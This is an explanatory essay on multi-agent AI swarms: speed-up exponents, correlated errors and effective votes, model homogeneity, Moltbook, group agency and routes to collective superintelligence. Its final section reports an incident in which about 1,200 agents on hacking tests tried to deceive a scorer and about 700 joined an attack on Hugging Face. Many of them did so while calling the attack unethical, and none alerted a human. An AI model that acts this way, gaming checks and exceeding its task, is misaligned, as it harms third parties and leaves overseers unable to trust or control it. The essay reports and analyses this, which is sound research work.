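With an exponent of 0.6, a hundred agents are about 16 times as fast as one. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take them 6.3 hours, but they would use 630 agent-hours. Across Ord's range of exponents, the speed-up would be between 10 and 25 times. The exponent describes only tasks that one agent could finish given enough time, so it doesn't apply to a case like SB26, where a lone agent with five times the budget never won. Teams can also be slower than a single agent. The coding teams that Samway and colleagues tested took between 1.4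 and 3.8 times as long.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit the idea that large swarms mostly add speed. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) shows that performance improved most between one agent and ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

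The largest swarm so far worked on a famous unsolved problem in mathematics about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved it in a few days. The proof is too recent to have passed the usual test for this problem, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution but waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians.

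Even a correct proof would not show that the swarm was necessary. Brown said on a podcast that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the unreleased model that the agents ran on. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are so expensive. If λ were 0.6, a tenth of the agents would have taken about four times as long, or a few weeks instead of a few days. Brown knows the work well, but his 10% figure is an informal estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it without a comparison run.

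### Why the results differ

The teams that clearly gained had members with different information, so they could tell each other something new. In the number task, members held different information from the start. In the games, the maze and the physics search, they acquired it by trying different things and observing the results. In the household simulator, the planner and the critic could tell the executor little that it could not work out for itself, much like debating models that all receive the same input.

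This may also explain why teams did better at building software in one study and single agents did better in another. Samway and colleagues gave their agents a program whose behaviour they had to discover, and several agents can discover more of it than one can in the same time. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents a document that already stated the requirements. That left less to discover, but the parts of the program still had to fit together, so dividing the work added coordination and brought little benefit.

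New information helps only if the other agents can tell whether it is right. They can immediately verify a finished level or a better packing score, but not a claim that part of a maze is empty. Five agents that split one agent's budget may also all run out before any of them finds something worth passing on. And when separate agents almost always succeed, as they did with eight in the maze, a team can hardly improve on them.

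This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, including their models, prompts and baselines. A direct test would keep the same games and team but hide the message that a level is complete. If the relay works because progress is verified, most of its advantage over separate agents should disappear.

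## Shared errors and shallow interaction as limits on collective intelligence

Agents that cannot check one another's findings can still vote on them. The classic argument for trusting the result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when one of two options is correct, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and the voters err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added.

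Suppose each voter is independently right 60% of the time. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

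### How many votes a group is worth

The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail for AI systems, because many of them learned from the same text. Their errors may be correlated, meaning that several systems get the same questions wrong, and adding more systems does not cancel these errors. The correlation ρ is 0 if the systems' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together.

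*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, a measure of how far that share tends to stray from p:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters, n, grows, which is why a large independent majority is so reliable. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. A group of correlated voters thus has the same variance as a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is

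effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, a hundred systems count as 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here.

The formula assumes that the voters are exchangeable, meaning that they all have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. Researchers usually apply it to real systems by putting in the average correlation. It also describes the spread of the votes, which does not settle how often the majority is right. Here are two sets of four questions, with the systems that get each question wrong:

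| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both sets, each system is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so ρ is 0 and the effective number is three. Yet the majority is right on three questions in the first set and on only one in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the systems fail at once.

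Voting can also work better than the formula suggests when a question has many possible answers. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the other votes are spread across many wrong answers. If 40 agents out of 100 give the right number and the other 60 give 60 different wrong ones, the right number wins, but it loses if those 60 all give the same wrong number.

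### Measurements of shared errors

The largest study of such mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two existing collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. It examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the second, where it would give 13%.

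Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the three best models may therefore get less independent advice than someone who consults three mediocre ones.

Models would sometimes agree on wrong answers even without shared training, because some wrong answers are especially plausible. The size of the effect also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms offered the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared errors could explain part of that difference, but so could shared good judgement,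 since competent recruiters would all reject an applicant who lacked the necessary qualifications.

The agreement rate on wrong answers is not the ρ in the formula, which concerns whether systems fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as

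9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes

The nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates were right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

The obvious remedies did not help. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, and keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Removing one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the panel slightly more accurate.

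Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these tests. That comparison favours people somewhat, because people also supplied the correct answers. If the models share a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence that differs from most people's, the method counts it as a shared error. But ambiguity cannot explain all the shared errors, since the nine models still counted as only 2.7 votes on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

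*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote sometimes missed it because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, the three models together are about as informative as 1.2 forecasters with independent errors. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from earlier research and do not show how correlated people's errors would have been on these questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every sensible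 forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The correlation can also vary greatly with the task. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated from what 62 tasks required, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the same two model families. The other models in that study had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. An effective number measured on one task is therefore a weak predictor of the effective number on another.

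### Failures that no vote can correct

If every system is wrong on a question, a vote among their answers must be wrong too. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the failures could reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, which Chen had to correct earlier. On graduate science questions without multiple-choice options, the rate of shared failure was 12.7%.

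On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. Choosing the right model for each question could close that gap, but Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing and none closed a meaningful part of it. The text of a question carried little information about which model would get it right.

The limit applies to any method that returns an answer one of the systems has already given. A team that combines partial results, like the trained teams that had to list all their numbers, can still produce an answer that none of its members had. Chen also found that a mixed group of models beat repeated runs of one model when the models were of similar individual quality. Differences between systems can therefore help, as long as the systems added for variety are not much worse than the rest.

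### Whether models have the same ideas

Groups also need variety when a task has no single right answer, as in a search for new designs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model, reporting 25 of the models in detail. A program converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared the lists to measure how similar the responses were, with identical responses scoring 1.

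Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may not supply different ideas. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

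*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these scores look more alarming than they are. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point, though they also state that this is not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that, even if they express different ideas. For example, a response comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief share a topic, a form and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score between 0.70 and 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

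The effect persists despite the critique. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses still used a river. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images made their wording much more varied but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

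People have also called time a river for more than two thousand years, so a comparison with human responses would help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared people and language models on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

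### Diversity and ability

A well-known theorem seems to promise that differences between problem solvers matter more than their individual ability. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004. In their model, a problem has a finite number of solutions, one of which is best. Each solver starts from some solution and improves it until stuck, and then a teammate takes over. The theorem's main premises are:

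1. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
2. For every solution except the best, some solver in the pool can improve it.
3. One kind of solver has the highest average result.

Under these conditions, a team chosen at random does better than an equally large team of the individually best solvers, if the pool and the team are large enough.

Suppose a bridge has four possible designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ruth can turn the designs worth 1 and 2 into the best one, but she cannot improve the design worth 3. Omar can turn only the design worth 3 into the best one. Over the four starting points, Ruth averages 3.75 and Omar 2.75. Two people with exactly Ruth's skills still average 3.75, because both get stuck on the design worth 3. Ruth and Omar together always reach 4.

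The general proof works similarly. In a large enough pool, the best performers are all copies of Ruth, while a large random team will almost certainly contain every kind of solver. By the second premise, someone on that team can always make the next improvement.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that Hong and Page's theorem, as originally stated, is false if any two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected version is trivial because it compares a team of clones with a team that has every skill in the pool, and the premises guarantee that those skills are enough. She also argued that the simulations published with the theorem showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

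In reply to this last point, the philosopher Daniel Singer argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulated teams' success. That year, Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the simulated problems in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The original problems assigned values to solutions at random, so skill at one problem was little use on another. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, expertise carried over better and teams of the best performers could win.

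Thompson's criticism is persuasive if the theorem is about people, since the experts on a committee are never identical. But a swarm of copies of the best available model is almost exactly the team that loses in the theorem, and its members may get stuck in the same places, however many there are. The second premise is harder to meet. It requires that some member of the pool can improve any inferior solution, and Chen's 17 problems suggest that adding more models may not supply such a member. A weaker model helps only if it can do something the stronger one cannot and the team can recognise the improvement.

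### Two million agents and few replies

Even a diverse population gains little from its differences if its members do not read one another's work. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and now has more than two million registered agents. It let researchers see what agents do when nobody assigns them to a team, and Li and colleagues studied this with their Superminds Test.

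They ran accounts that looked like ordinary members and posted three kinds of task. The hardest were expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Next came school arithmetic problems whose facts were spread over comments by several accounts, so an agent had to read and combine them. In the easiest, an agent only had to continue a count by posting the next number.

| Tier | Posts | Posts without a reply | Result where agents replied |
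|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment in 4 of 35 threads |
| Combining information | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

On the expert questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone was right 15.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 7.0% of the time. Moltbook's threads contained a correct comment for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussions as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14%. Nearly all of this difference arises because most questions drew no comments. On the 35 that did, Claude was right 20.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 14.3%, compared with 8.6% for the discussions, a gap of only two to four questions.

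More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often praising a question without attempting it. To test whether the discussions contained useful ideas, Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better on the questions, one did the same and five did worse.

In the arithmetic task, eleven of the twelve comments that offered a solution were correct, which shows that the failure came from how the agents' interaction was structured and not simply from a lack of ability.

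One could object that the test measured whether agents would answer strangers' questions when they had no reason to. Moltbook gave them no shared task or reward, and a post may have received no reply because few agents saw it. The study therefore shows only that collective intelligence did not appear by itself, since it did not test what two million agents could do if somebody organised them.

Discussions beyond the researchers' own posts were also shallow. Across the network, they were about one reply deep, and even the most popular posts averaged a depth of only 1.5. However, *MoltGraph* (2026) found three accounts in one community whose comments drew further comments on the same post 97% of the time. A burst of comments is still weak evidence of collaboration, because agents can all react to a post without building on what the others wrote.

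### How far people steered the accounts

Moltbook's two million agents do not act independently of people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which an owner sets an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners may dictate nearly everything, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. A flaw in the site also let people post directly under any agent's name.

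Ning Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at its timing. The software that runs most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.5.

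Ning Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were ambiguous. Posts about a new religion, machine consciousness and hostility to humanity attracted worldwide attention. Li traced six such phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are rough because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting, for example if its computer was switched off, and an owner can write propaganda for an agent to post every four hours. Neither the content of the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' accounts matched the timing classes. The best support for the classes comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six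 hours afterwards. This suggests that their owners were paying close attention, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

Human steering weakens the most dramatic claims about Moltbook and makes the Superminds Test harder to interpret. If an owner told 88 agents to advertise a cryptocurrency, their failure to help with arithmetic reflects the owner's instructions. The test evaluated the agents together with the people who configured them and the site that connected them.

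### Agreement without better judgement

Agents can coordinate without a leader when they are rewarded for it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had agents repeatedly pair up and try to choose the same label. The agents remembered their earlier encounters, and the population gradually settled on one label that nobody had imposed. On Moltbook, by contrast, an agent lost nothing by ignoring the others.

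The populations also developed collective biases, settling on some labels more often than expected by chance. This could happen even when the agents showed no preference in their first encounter. Ashery and colleagues trace the bias to the different memories that agents build up as they interact.

As a simplified example, suppose 50 agents start by saying Q and 50 by saying M. When two agents meet and disagree, the one that said Q switches 60% of the time and the one that said M switches 40% of the time. Each disagreement therefore adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 agents to the M side on average, and after enough meetings nearly everybody says M. Anyone who tested only the agents' opening choices would have found them unbiased and missed the difference in switching rates that decided the outcome.

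Settling on M is an achievement for the group, because everyone benefits from using the same word. But Q would have served just as well, so the choice of M is no evidence of good judgement. A convention becomes the right choice when enough others follow it, as with driving on the left in Britain. The jury theorem, however, applies only when there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on how people vote.

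The same process could do harm if the question had a correct answer. Suppose a hundred agents each inspect a bridge, and 60 correctly conclude that it is unsafe. If they report independently, the majority gives the right warning. If they instead meet in pairs and adjust their answers until they match, a slight tendency to switch towards "safe" could bring all hundred to the wrong conclusion, even though none of them had learned anything new about the bridge.

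## Whether a society of AI agents could act as one superintelligent agent

To be one superintelligent agent, a society of AI agents would need both to act as one and to be highly intelligent, and a group can have either property without the other. A hundred agents that all settle on the same answer can look like a single mind, even if the answer is wrong. The trustees of a village hall act as one when they sign a contract or sue a builder, though together they may be no cleverer than their best member. Astronomers together know far more than any one of them does, but they don't sign contracts or decide where to point a telescope as a single body.

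### Intelligence by speed, quality or number

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now.

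Suppose a laboratory needs a vaccine within a year. A speed superintelligence could do a century of thinking in that time, and a quality superintelligence might have an idea that would never occur to a human researcher. A collective superintelligence could put a hundred thousand researchers of ordinary ability on the problem. That would help a great deal if the work can be split into parts, but not much if each step depends on the result of the last.

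Collective superintelligence is a much higher standard than collective intelligence, which requires a group only to beat its best member. A collective superintelligence must beat every existing system, including large companies and whole research communities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The AI teams that have clearly outperformed their members did so on narrow tasks, such as grid games and packing problems, so none of them is close to meeting this standard.

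Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, nevertheless list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI systems that improve AI systems. The collective route looks promising partly because the number of agents could grow so quickly. Each year, by their estimate, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same hardware go about 3 times as far. Together these give

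1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

or roughly a tenfold increase a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion agents for every one they can run today, which is more than one for each person on Earth. Even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs a billion dollars now would then cost just under a thousand in ten years.

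They stress that these trends may not last. The calculation also counts only the number of agents, and a very large number may achieve little more together than a small one.

### The argument that the next leap will be plural

Evans and colleagues argue that organisation matters more than numbers. They think the traditional picture of the singularity, in which one machine mind improves itself until it is godlike, is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has four steps:

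1. Intelligence is social. It comes from interaction between different perspectives, and even human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains.
3. AI models that reason well already do so by simulating a debate.
4. The next leap will therefore come from societies of people and AI systems, not from a single mind.

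The first step is true of where people's knowledge comes from, but that does not determine how they use it. A chess player who has studied thousands of other people's games still plays alone. Similarly, if a model's weights are a compressed record of human communication, as Evans and colleagues hold, one model could contain much of what a society has learned and still be a single mind.

For the second step, they cite the growth of primate intelligence with social group size, the invention of language, and the later inventions of writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was. Writing and bureaucracy are good examples, but primate intelligence is not, because that example rests on the finding that species living in larger groups tend to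 have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Group life may have driven this growth, but it was an improvement in individual brains.

One reason organisation mattered so much in human history is that people could not enlarge their brains, so they could only get more intelligence by working together. AI developers can train a larger model as well as combine existing ones. They have done both, and OpenAI's Noam Brown credited the Navier–Stokes result mostly to the model rather than the swarm of agents.

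Evans and colleagues expect this society to consist of "centaurs", combinations of people and machines that form and dissolve many times a day, rather than of AI agents alone. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with a hundred colleagues in the afternoon. An agent could also copy itself to divide up a task, and the copies could make further copies if they got stuck. Because they expect the society to grow like a city, they want new institutions for agents as well as better agents.

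### A debate inside one model

The third step rests on an experiment reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by a team that includes Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They studied models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Evans and colleagues, the reasoning often reads like a conversation among people with different points of view, who raise questions, check claims and settle disagreements. A model working out how long a tank takes to empty might write that the tank holds 80 litres, object that it may not be full, and then reread the question to check.

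Long reasoning gives a model more chances to catch mistakes, whether or not it reads like a conversation, so the resemblance alone would be weak evidence that conversational structure improves accuracy. The researchers therefore prompted the models to reason more conversationally and also amplified this behaviour directly. They conclude that the conversational structure helps make the models more accurate on hard problems, and that longer thinking alone does not explain the improvement. That would also explain why models rewarded only for correct answers began to argue with themselves.

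This is reasonable evidence that arguing with itself helps a model to reason, but much weaker evidence about societies. All the voices come from the same weights and draw on the same text, so none can add information that wasn't available to the others. Whether they are distinct "perspectives" is partly a matter of interpretation, since the same text could also be described as a single reasoner checking its work.

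The experiment also did not compare a model that debates with itself against a team of separate agents. If anything, it somewhat supports the opposing view, because a model that can produce both sides of an argument has less need of other agents to argue with.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They compare the reasoning of current models to the transcript of a town hall meeting, a single conversation without the hierarchy, specialisation and division of labour of an effective organisation. They also say that researchers do not yet know which findings hold for social reasoning in general and which depend on how developers trained these models. That question is worth researching, but it does not support the claim that it is almost certainly wrong to expect a single superintelligent mind.

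### Collective stupidity and identical copies

Groups can also make their members less intelligent. Holme raises this objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post otherwise full of admiration for Evans. He points to the quality of public debate about AI, and to science, where each additional researcher seems to produce less than the one before. Perhaps collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity long enough for humanity to reach its present knowledge, and the two now roughly cancel out. If so, agents that learned from that knowledge would face the same "wall of stupidity" as people.

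Holme offers this as a possibility and gives no data for it. Diminishing returns in science are also poor evidence of stupidity, because scientists may have made the easier discoveries first. But the mechanism he describes is real. Populations of agents have developed biases that no member showed at the start, and panels of models have done worse than their best member. The effect probably varies by subject, because a proof-checking program will reject an invalid proof however many agents accept it, and no comparable check exists for housing policy.

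He also wants people to stop arguing from analogies with human society, including his own. AI systems are now modelled on people, but commercial pressure may soon make them quite different. They already differ in one large way, which is that the agents in a swarm are often copies of one model, whereas the scribes, lawyers and farmers whose cooperation produced earlier leaps all knew different things.

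The collective route that Genewein and colleagues describe depends on how far a group of identical models can surpass one of them, which is still an open question. If the copies only vote, they are unlikely to surpass it by much. At the average error correlation that Kohli measured among nine different models, even ten billion judges would count as fewer than three independent votes. Copies of one model would probably do even worse, because they share more of their errors.

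Copies of a model can do much better if they divide a search, because each then sees something different. A billion copies could test a billion candidate drugs. However, if the model has a blind spot that makes it dismiss the right kind of drug, all the copies will dismiss it. A collective of copies might therefore resemble Bostrom's speed superintelligence, doing the same kind of work as one model but far more of it in the same time.

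### When a group is an agent

Evans and colleagues contrast a city with a single mind, but they note that a corporation or a state can act with a collective agency that none of its members fully controls. So a system with many members may still be one agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how in *Group Agency* (2011).

On List and Pettit's account, an agent represents how things are, has aims, and acts to bring the world closer to those aims. It must also be minimally rational, so that it usually notices and addresses conflicts between its judgements. None of this requires consciousness. A group can meet these conditions if its members organise themselves in the right way, and List and Pettit use the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting, to show that such a group can hold views of its own.

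Suppose a water company asks three AI agents whether to replace a pipe. All three accept the company's rule, which is to replace a pipe if it is made of lead and supplies homes, and otherwise to leave it alone. They have read different records and reach different conclusions:

| | Is the pipe lead? | Does it supply homes? | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
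| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. Most agents believe the pipe is lead, most believe it supplies homes, and most believe the company should leave it in the ground, yet they all accept a rule that lead pipes supplying homes should be removed.

The group can resolve this by voting only on the final question, in which case the pipe stays. But it then can't explain the decision to a resident, because most of its members think the pipe is lead and most think it supplies homes. Or the group can vote on the two factual questions and apply the rule to the results. It then replaces the pipe and can explain why, even though two of its three members think the pipe should stay.

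List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members may hold, counts the members equally, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to be consistent must give up one of these conditions. In practice, its judgement on some question will then often differ from what most members think.

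The pressure grows over time. If the group announced in March that the pipe was lead and in April that it supplied homes, then in May it must either contradict itself or order a replacement that most of its members oppose. To stay consistent, a group will sometimes have to overrule its own majority. In this sense, its judgements and aims cannot be read off from those of its members. The three agents' votes on the facts still determine the result, so the group has no separate mind, but anyone who polled them on whether to replace the pipe would predict the wrong decision.

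The dilemma arises only if members disagree. Three copies of one model that had read the same records would probably fill in identical rows, and anyone could learn the group's view by asking one of them. Such a group could still act as one, but only because each member would do the same thing separately.

### A megasystem that nobody designed

List and Pettit discuss organisations whose members set up a procedure on purpose. The philosopher Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that something with a kind of agency could also form by accident, out of AI services that different companies built for different purposes.

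Schneider begins with a new version of the global brain hypothesis. Some AI systems already far exceed people in some respects but fail badly in others, and she calls these savants. She predicts that one or more of them will acquire an integrated presence across the internet, tied to the leading apps and search engines. People who exchange feedback with such a system, whether through a phone or a brain implant, become working parts of it and so part of a global brain. Unlike earlier writers, Schneider does not claim that this brain would be conscious or that it would include the whole internet. In January 2025 she thought that such a network might already exist and, if not, probably would within five to ten years.

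A single company may control a network of this kind. Google's search, email, maps and documents share data and serve aims that the company sets, so if they add up to an agent, that agent is just Google. A "megasystem" that forms across companies is more troubling. In an argument she first made with Kyle Kilian, Schneider says that companies test and correct their own products one at a time, but products from different companies increasingly interact, which can have effects that nobody would expect from knowing each product. She argues that nobody can test or correct the whole system because no company or government has authority over it. She compares the present approach to studying one bird in order to understand a flock.

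The claim that interaction produces surprises is easy to accept. Suppose two online shops sell the same £20 book. One shop's program always charges 10% more than its rival, and the other's always charges 1% less. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 1.1 × 0.99, or 1.089. After 30 rounds the book costs about £258, although neither shop wanted that price or wrote it into its program.

But the two programs do not aim to sell expensive books. If someone changed one rule, the price would stop rising, and the pair would not look for another way to raise it. An agent, by contrast, tends to try another method when one is blocked. Schneider's evidence for more purposeful behaviour is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects to keep them from the other side. The researchers had given the players their goals, so the experiment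 shows that agents can find unexpected means, but not that a group of agents can acquire an aim of its own.

The difficulty arises partly because Schneider uses "agential" in a sense common in computer security, for any system that can take independent action, such as attacking a network, without continuous human oversight. She says this does not require beliefs, desires or intentions. A megasystem could therefore be agential and dangerous without meeting List and Pettit's conditions.

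Schneider also warns that nobody may be able to tell where a megasystem begins and ends. One app can belong to several networks, each using its data differently, and some members may be secret. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control a megasystem or show that one exists, because you can't say that a group has an aim its members lack without knowing who the members are.

### The Hugging Face attack

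An incident in July 2026 allows a better test, because investigators could identify most of the agents involved and read what they wrote. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

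OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness, and it was supposed to work in isolation. But perhaps 30% to 40% of the tests were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Some of the agents given these tests looked for ways to cheat and, in the process, discovered one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

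Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tests. They did not submit the answers because they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not using any such check. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. This search led about 700 agents to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

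The agents also organised themselves. One agent with a large allowance of computation took over the notes of the agent that had sent the first message on the main board, and began to assign work. During its active periods it issued about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also developed rules for shared resources: an "owner" was responsible for each resource, and others could call for a hold or a veto. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages.

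In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file after nobody objected. B later thanked D and took no further action. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it might email the owner of a private dataset. One of them vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

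At other times the rules failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a hold.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack. METR quotes one that called it malicious and decided to stay away, and War on the Rocks quotes another that objected to "clearly infrastructure hacking". METR does not say how many refused, but they were probably few, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began soon joined. Most of the 500 or so agents that never took part were therefore probably not on the board then. Many of those that joined had written that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but carried on anyway. None alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

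These findings call for some caution. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. OpenAI also chose which period they could examine.

### Whether the swarm was a group agent

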